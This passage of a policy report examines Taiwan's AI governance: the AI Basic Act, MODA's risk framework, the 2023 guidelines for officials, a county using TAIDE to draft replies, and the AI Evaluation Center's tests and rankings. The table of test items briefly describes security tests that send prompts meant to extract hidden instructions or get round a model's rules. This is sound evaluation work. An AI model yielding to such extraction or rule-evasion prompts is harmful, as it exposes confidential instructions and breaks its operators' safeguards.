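In the third step, the regulator must ignore existing safeguards and classify a use as high-risk if, without them, it could seriously harm national security, basic rights, life, property, social order or the environment. The regulator considers safeguards only in the fourth step, where the options range from voluntary codes and training to compulsory labels, prior approval, outside audits and bans. It must also weigh what society loses by not using AI. If a use's dangers are still unclear, the regulator should keep monitoring it.

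This method covers many uses of AI, because many look dangerous when all safeguards are disregarded. Its reach will depend largely on how each regulator interprets "serious". The framework places no duties directly on companies. The lawyers Tseng and Cheng, in *MODA Establishes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Classification Framework*, describe it as a common guideline for sector regulators, and the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *AI Risk Taxonomy and Assessment Framework* likewise leaves those regulators to write binding, enforceable rules.

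The framework has no separate type for the worry that led to TAIDE, that a model might unintentionally answer from a mainland Chinese point of view. The "cognitive warfare and information sovereignty" type covers only people who use AI to manipulate public debate. Regulators could place the problem under misleading information or the loss of cultural variety. One of the framework's examples of serious harm offers more direct support for sovereign AI. In that example, a few suppliers control core technology, and their withdrawal would threaten national security.

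Alongside the Act, the legislature also passed a resolution asking MODA and other ministries for a human rights impact assessment within three months. The resulting report, *AI 應用發展人權影響評估報告*, identifies risks in areas such as public administration, job matching and finance. MODA calls it an interim stocktaking and leaves concrete measures to the responsible authorities.

The strategy committee first met on 23 June 2026. According to SETN's *「國家人工智慧戰略特別委員會」首次會議* (2026), Cho listed TAIDE among the government's achievements and asked the members to help write the blueprint. He also cited a four-year cabinet programme of more than NT$130 billion that covers computing power, sovereign AI, applications and training. The Central News Agency's *卓榮泰定調主權AI* (2026) reports that the committee chose education, medicine, finance and justice as showcase fields for sovereign AI. The law gives city and county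 leaders seats on the committee, but NOWnews (2026) reported that the mayors of Taipei and Taichung did not attend.

The government does not appear to have adopted the blueprint yet. In September, NSTC deputy minister Su Chen-kang again spoke of a two-year period for building risk management and data governance (謝, 2026, *AI「降速」聲浪！政院：AI發展與應用仍是全球重要趨勢*). The Act sets no deadline for the blueprint, although the committee must meet at least once a year.

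### The 2023 guidelines for officials

On 31 August 2023, more than two years before the Act, the cabinet approved the NSTC's draft reference guidelines for the use of generative AI by the Executive Yuan and the bodies under it (*行政院及所屬機關（構）使用生成式AI參考指引*). In June 2026 Cho still cited them as groundwork for the Act and mentioned no replacement.

The guidelines have ten points. The official in charge of a task must make the final judgement on anything the AI produces. An agency may not base an administrative action directly on unconfirmed output, or use such output as the only basis for a decision. It should disclose appropriately that it uses generative AI, follow the laws on security, personal data and copyright, and ask its contractors to observe the guidelines too.

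The rules on secrecy are stricter. Officials must write confidential documents themselves, without generative AI. They may not give an AI system confidential information, personal data or anything that their agency has not agreed to publish, and they may not ask it questions that could involve such information. However, if an agency runs a closed model on its own premises and has confirmed that the system is secure, staff may use the model according to the confidentiality level of the document or information.

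The exception comes after the rule about what officials may enter, so it does not clearly lift the ban on drafting confidential documents. An agency could reasonably let a local model summarise an internal file that contains personal data, but it would have less justification for letting the model write a confidential memorandum.

The exception gives TAIDE its clearest official use, since agencies can run it on their own servers. But the exception depends on where the model runs, so an agency that installed Google's original Gemma on the same server would also qualify. TAIDE's advantage over Gemma therefore has to come from better Chinese and better knowledge of Taiwan.

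The generative AI guidelines are a "reference" and carry no penalties of their own, although an official who leaks secrets or personal data can break other laws. Under the guidelines, agencies "may" write their own usage rules or internal controls, but Article 19 of the AI Basic Act now requires them to do so.

### A county office that wants to use TAIDE

Suppose a county's social affairs office wants TAIDE to draft replies to letters from citizens. An official would read and send each one. Five instruments bear on the plan:

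| Instrument | Does it bind the county? | What it demands or offers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Basic Act, Article 19 | Yes | A risk assessment, a plan for the risks, and usage rules or internal controls |
| Personal Data Protection Act | Yes | A lawful ground and purpose for using the personal data in letters, with stricter rules for health and criminal records |
| 2023 guidelines | Only if the county adopts them | Human judgement, disclosure, and no personal data outside a closed local model |
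| MODA's risk framework | No | A list of risks and a test for serious harm |
| MODA's public-sector handbook | No | Practical advice |

The county has to start with Article 19, which refers to "the government". Article 2 makes county governments the competent authorities at local level, so it is hard to argue that Article 19 doesn't cover them. The risk framework is written for regulators surveying an industry, but the office can borrow its method. According to a university notice of February 2026, MODA has also revised its handbook after a year's trial and published it for agencies to consult.

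The assessment should separate the kinds of letter, because a reply about opening hours can do little damage, while a reply to someone disputing the refusal of a disability allowance can affect that person's income and rights. The framework's examples of serious harm include decisions on relief payments made without fair procedure. The office might let TAIDE draft the routine answers and have staff write the rest.

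Most letters contain a name, an address and a personal problem, and some describe an illness, so privacy should determine where the model runs. The guidelines formally cover only the Executive Yuan and bodies under it, not self-governing counties, but other public bodies are invited to base their own rules on them. A county that did so would install TAIDE on a closed local server, check its security, limit staff access and tell citizens that AI was used in drafting the reply. It would also have to give officials enough time to read the drafts properly, because officials who sign in a hurry would not be exercising the human judgement that the rules require.

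A small county without a suitable server could use TAIDE on the NCHC's machines, which would keep the letters in Taiwan but send them outside the county's premises. The guidelines do not make clear whether the exception for closed local models would still apply. MODA may eventually offer another option, since its *Smart Government Digital Development and Enhancement Plan* (2026) includes a pilot environment for government uses of language models and improvements to local governments' digital services.

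None of the instruments sets a minimum accuracy for the drafts, requires the county to choose a model that the AI Evaluation Center has tested, or gives the citizen a right to a reply written by a person. It is also unclear who is liable if TAIDE generates a false deadline, an official overlooks the mistake and a citizen loses an allowance. Article 17 provides for clear rules on responsibility and remedies only for high-risk uses, and the government has until January 2028 to write them. The commentator 再米 (2026) raised this problem in *政府AI治理應明定權責與補救程序* soon after the cabinet announced its committee, urging the government to turn the division of work among ministries into procedures that ordinary people can understand. Until such procedures exist, the citizen would have to use the ordinary routes for appealing against an official decision or claiming compensation from the state.

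## How the AI Evaluation Center tests models, and how TAIDE fared

### Three meanings of "trustworthy"

A county official who asks whether TAIDE is trustworthy could be asking whether its makers obtained the training text lawfully, whether its answers are safe and accurate, or whether it fits Taiwanese language and values. A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, a model trained only on licensed text could still make up deadlines, and one that uses Taiwanese idiom perfectly could leak personal data.

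| Meaning | What TAIDE can claim | Can a test measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful training data | Yes for the Taiwanese text, no for the foreign base model | No, someone has to check the licences |
| Safe and accurate output | Partly, on its makers' own evidence | Yes, for particular tasks and attacks |
| Fit with Taiwanese language and values | A stated aim, with some evidence from its makers | Yes for language and knowledge; for values, only after someone decides which answers are right |

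The strongest reason to call TAIDE trustworthy is its use of lawful data, though this applies only to the Taiwanese text that the team licensed. Test questions cannot confirm that the data was lawful, because a model's answers do not show who gave permission to use which texts.

In May 2024 the NCHC wrote that the first models excelled at their five office tasks and could prevent inappropriate responses. In a slide presentation from the same year, the TAIDE team instead emphasised that the model was tuned for Taiwanese usage, knowledge, culture and values.

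### Evaluation, certification and legal approval

The AI Evaluation Center (AIEC) provides evaluations (評測), which the Administration for Digital Industries defines in its draft guide of March 2024 as testing an AI product or system and assessing the results. The guide distinguishes this from certification (驗證), in which a laboratory or developer submits written evidence and a separate body judges it, and from accreditation (認證), in which an official body recognises that a testing organisation is competent to do a particular kind of work.

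Legal approval is different again, because a firm that needs it cannot lawfully sell or use its product without it, and only a regulator with statutory authority can require it. The guide is voluntary and addresses five industries under MODA, including telecoms and cybersecurity. It does not require a model to pass the evaluation before going on the market.

The guide recommends tests only for high-risk language models, using four risk levels borrowed from the draft of the European Union's AI Act. Chatbots fall into the "limited risk" group, whose makers can decide for themselves whether to have them tested. The guide would therefore recommend testing a general assistant such as TAIDE only if someone used it for a high-risk purpose, such as deciding on welfare benefits.

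### How the centre works

MODA launched the centre at Taipei Tech university on 6 December 2023. Developers from TAIDE, Meta and Microsoft attended, according to Taipei Tech's *2023 Ministry of Digital Affairs launches AI product and system evaluation center* (2023). A steering committee sets the evaluation rules, and a technical review group checks that the test items are sound and complete. MODA works on the tests with the Industrial Technology Research Institute, a large applied research body, and the National Institute of Cyber Security.

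The ministry also planned a second tier of laboratories, which would run the centre's tools for developers and issue reports. When the centre launched, the ministry expected to set up laboratories and certification bodies in 2024. By April 2024 Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, expected private laboratories to start the following year. Two years later, the ministry reported to the legislature on the centre's work. It did not mention any private AI laboratory, and described the centre itself as the provider of tests.

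The guide and Tang's account together give the following procedure:

1. The developer applies for a test.
2. The developer connects the model through an API, a channel that lets one program send requests to another, and provides its settings, such as how much randomness it allows in its answers. The tester can then confirm that the test covers the right version.
3. The tester selects the items, the risk level and the field of use on a web page.
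4. The testing tool sends its questions to the model, checks the answers and works out how many are correct.
5. The developer receives a report, and can compare it with the results for earlier versions.

The ten evaluation items are safety, explainability, resilience, fairness, accuracy, transparency, accountability, reliability, privacy and security. The guide describes test procedures for only five of them.

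| Item | What the tester does | What the tester looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Asks for text that calls for distinctively Taiwanese words | Taiwanese vocabulary |
| Reliability | Asks for the keywords of a short passage, or adds typing errors to a sentence | The right keywords, despite the errors |
| Security | Sends prompts that try to extract hidden instructions or get round the model's rules | No leak and no broken rule |
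| Privacy | Asks questions about identity, telephone and credit card numbers | No reply that contains such a number |
| Fairness | Changes one trait in a question, such as sex, religion or politics | The same answer |

Accountability and the other items without a procedure are harder to automate. Tang said that experts or the public would have to help judge whatever software could not.

Tang gave a sample question in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, a transcript from April 2024. It asks the model to translate a request for some potato into Taiwanese Mandarin. A good answer uses 馬鈴薯, the usual word in Taiwan. The mainland word, 土豆, is marked wrong because it often means peanut in Taiwan and could confuse people there. The centre takes its correct answers from official vocabulary and common Taiwanese terms.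 It planned to give developers only a sample of the questions, which makes it harder to train a model to pass.

This question tests vocabulary, although the guide defines accuracy as how close an output is to the truth. A model could pass and still give a citizen the wrong deadline for an appeal. Tang conceded that the criterion was "somewhat domestic" and said it was the only one missing from the risk framework of NIST, the American standards agency.

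### The ranking of models

The centre's most visible work is now a comparison of models from around the world. By the end of 2025 it had tested 90 products and models that companies had submitted, and 77 open models on its own initiative. In July 2026 the digital minister, Lin Yi-jing, said the centre had assessed 163 language models, according to the Central News Agency's *林宜敬：AIEC以台灣觀點評測模型 主權AI可創造商機* (2026). By September the number had reached 188, according to 吳 (2026) in *數發部台灣主權AI評測出爐 本土模型「雅婷智慧」奪第4*.

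The comparison covers how well models understand traditional Chinese, Taiwanese society and Taiwan's values. *讓你的AI懂臺灣！數位發展部公布臺灣主權AI評測結果，攜手產官打造可信任AI生態系* (邱, 2026) reports that the centre tests language and society with Chinese and social studies questions from the past five years of the university entrance examination, and bases its values questions on points on which Taiwanese society has "a degree of consensus".

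Exam questions are useful because they have settled answers and MODA did not write them. But past papers are public, so a model may have been trained on the questions and answers, and memorization could explain part of a high score. The exams also test what a school-leaver should know, which differs from the skills needed to draft an official letter.

Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took the first three places in September, and Yating, a Taiwanese model, came fourth. At the press conference where the ministry released the results, Lin said that large language models generally lack local knowledge and a Taiwanese point of view. The test measured both, so the American models' lead complicates the case for a national model.

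Local models still have uses despite this result. An agency that needs one for confidential files would learn more from a ranking of small open models. Taiwanese models may also do better on values than on the other two abilities. Wang reports in *APMIC's Traditional Chinese model ACE-1 ranks in global top 5* that the Taiwanese company APMIC announced it had ranked first for values and in the top five overall in results the centre published on 6 May 2026.

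### TAIDE's results

TAIDE was among the first models the centre tested. In April 2024, when the public version was TAIDE-LX-7B, Tang said that its evaluation had begun as a pilot and invited other developers to join. Tang made the offer to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI at a meeting on 17 April. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, all four responded positively, and Meta and OpenAI preliminarily agreed to submit models.

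The outcome of the TAIDE pilot does not appear to be public. Neither the ministry's April 2026 report on the centre nor its September press release gives a score for any version of TAIDE, including the two built on Google's Gemma. The centre may well have tested them, since Tang told the companies that it needs no permission to test open-weight models. The September ranking shows only that TAIDE was not in the top four. The press release names four industry speakers who shared their experience of the tests, none of whom represented TAIDE.

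The available evidence therefore comes from the people who built the model. According to the Taiwan FactCheck Center, Tsai Tzong-han, who led TAIDE's model group, said in 2024 that it came close to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on the five office tasks. In November 2024 the NSTC gave the Control Yuan a comparison with two of Meta's models. In that comparison, the 8-billion-parameter TAIDE performed almost as well on the five tasks as Llama 3.1 70B, which has nearly nine times as many parameters, and scored far higher for accuracy than Llama 3 8B.

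The comparison with Llama 3 8B is more useful because the two models are the same size. If the gap is real, it suggests that training on Taiwanese text improved TAIDE's performance. But the NSTC chose the tasks and reported on its own model, and the Control Yuan's report gives neither the scores nor the method. The comparison is also two years old and doesn't cover the Gemma-based versions. An agency choosing a model today would want to know how much better the February 2026 TAIDE is than the original Gemma 3 12B, and the centre could measure this with the tests it already runs.

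### How companies and the government use the tests

In October 2025 APMIC announced that its model ACE-1-24B had passed the centre's trustworthiness test, according to mashdigi's *APMIC ACE-1-24B passed the AIEC trustworthy test certification*. The company called it one of the first traditional Chinese models to pass, and marketed it as a safer choice for banks, manufacturers and government bodies that want to keep their data in Taiwan. The announcement calls the pass a certification, but under the guide's definitions it is an evaluation. The announcement gives no scores, so buyers cannot tell by how much the model passed.

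The government has also used testing to justify keeping products out. In November 2025 the Taipei Times reported that the National Security Bureau, Taiwan's main intelligence agency, had investigated five Chinese AI tools: DeepSeek, Doubao, Yiyan, Tongyi and Yuanbao. The bureau found security risks and said the tools produced propaganda for the Chinese Communist Party, biased history and disinformation. Hou Yi-hsiu, the deputy digital minister, told legislators that the bureau had worked within MODA's testing framework and that the evaluation centre had run tests too. Hou also said no government agency may use Chinese-made AI applications.

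The tests supplied evidence for that ban, but its legal force comes from the amended Cyber Security Management Act. Since 1 December 2025, the Act has barred agencies from installing or using products that endanger national cybersecurity, including Chinese brands of information technology. It would still apply to a Chinese model that scored well on the entrance examination.

### Who decides what Taiwan's values are

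People in Taiwan disagree about national identity and relations with China, so a values test could easily end up measuring agreement with whichever government is in power. Lin has said that a model usually reflects the outlook and ideology of the country that trained it. A test that a ministry sets could similarly reflect the ministry's views. The September press release does not explain how the centre measured consensus or who wrote the questions.

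The best reply is that the centre can ask the public. Tang said the centre wanted to work out with the whole of society which models fit society's norms, "instead of government dictating what is acceptable or not". The ministry has experience with public consultation. In 2023 it combined an online opinion tool with workshops in Taipei and Tainan to produce principles for training TAIDE. In March 2024 it texted 200,000 randomly selected people and gathered about 450 participants online to discuss how AI affects the reliability of information.

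Those exercises show that public deliberation is practical, but the ministry has not shown that it used public deliberation to develop the values questions. It could publish old questions and the survey results behind each "right" answer, and drop any question that divides the public. Competing tests would also help. In the sponsored article *AI 夠不夠「台」，誰說了算？* (2026), the software company iKala promotes one called TMMLU+, which has questions in 66 fields. A company has its own interests, but with several tests in use, no single body decides what counts as Taiwanese.

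### Whether the government can judge its own model

The NSTC builds TAIDE and MODA tests it, but the two have only limited independence from each other. Both belong to the same cabinet, and MODA encourages software firms to use TAIDE and ran the workshops that shaped its training. In September 2023, a deputy digital minister said the NSTC would evaluate and test TAIDE itself, according to the Taipei Times.

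The centre does not appear to have favoured the state's model in its September ranking, which put three foreign companies first and a private Taiwanese model fourth. Outsiders can also download TAIDE and test it themselves. The centre has worked with LNE, France's national testing laboratory, to study how to test models on dialects and proverbs, and it planned to try out an AI certification scheme from the American safety company UL Solutions in 2026.

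These are good reasons to trust the ranking as a whole, but the objection still applies to TAIDE. A tester shows its independence by publishing results that embarrass its own side, and MODA has not drawn attention to any TAIDE result, good or bad. Publishing each TAIDE version's scores alongside Gemma's would do more to settle the doubt than another partnership.

### Whether a voluntary test changes anything

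Firms that expect to do well have the most reason to volunteer for testing. A firm with a weak model can stay away, or take the test and not disclose the result. MODA's figures count the products and models tested, but do not show how many failed or whether any developer changed a model afterwards.

The public ranking weakens this objection, because the centre can test an open model whether or not its maker agrees. A low ranking could drive customers away, and APMIC's publicity suggests that companies care about their position. According to Taiwan News, Lin said that the evaluations should help users understand the abilities and risks of different models. Developers can also use repeated tests to check whether an update has made a model worse.

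The centre plans to test specialised models for fields such as law and finance, and MODA wants the responsible ministries to supply rules and expert knowledge for the questions. If a financial regulator or a hospital required a good result before a model could be used, developers would have to take the test seriously. The test would then need to measure whether answers are correct, which the potato question does not.
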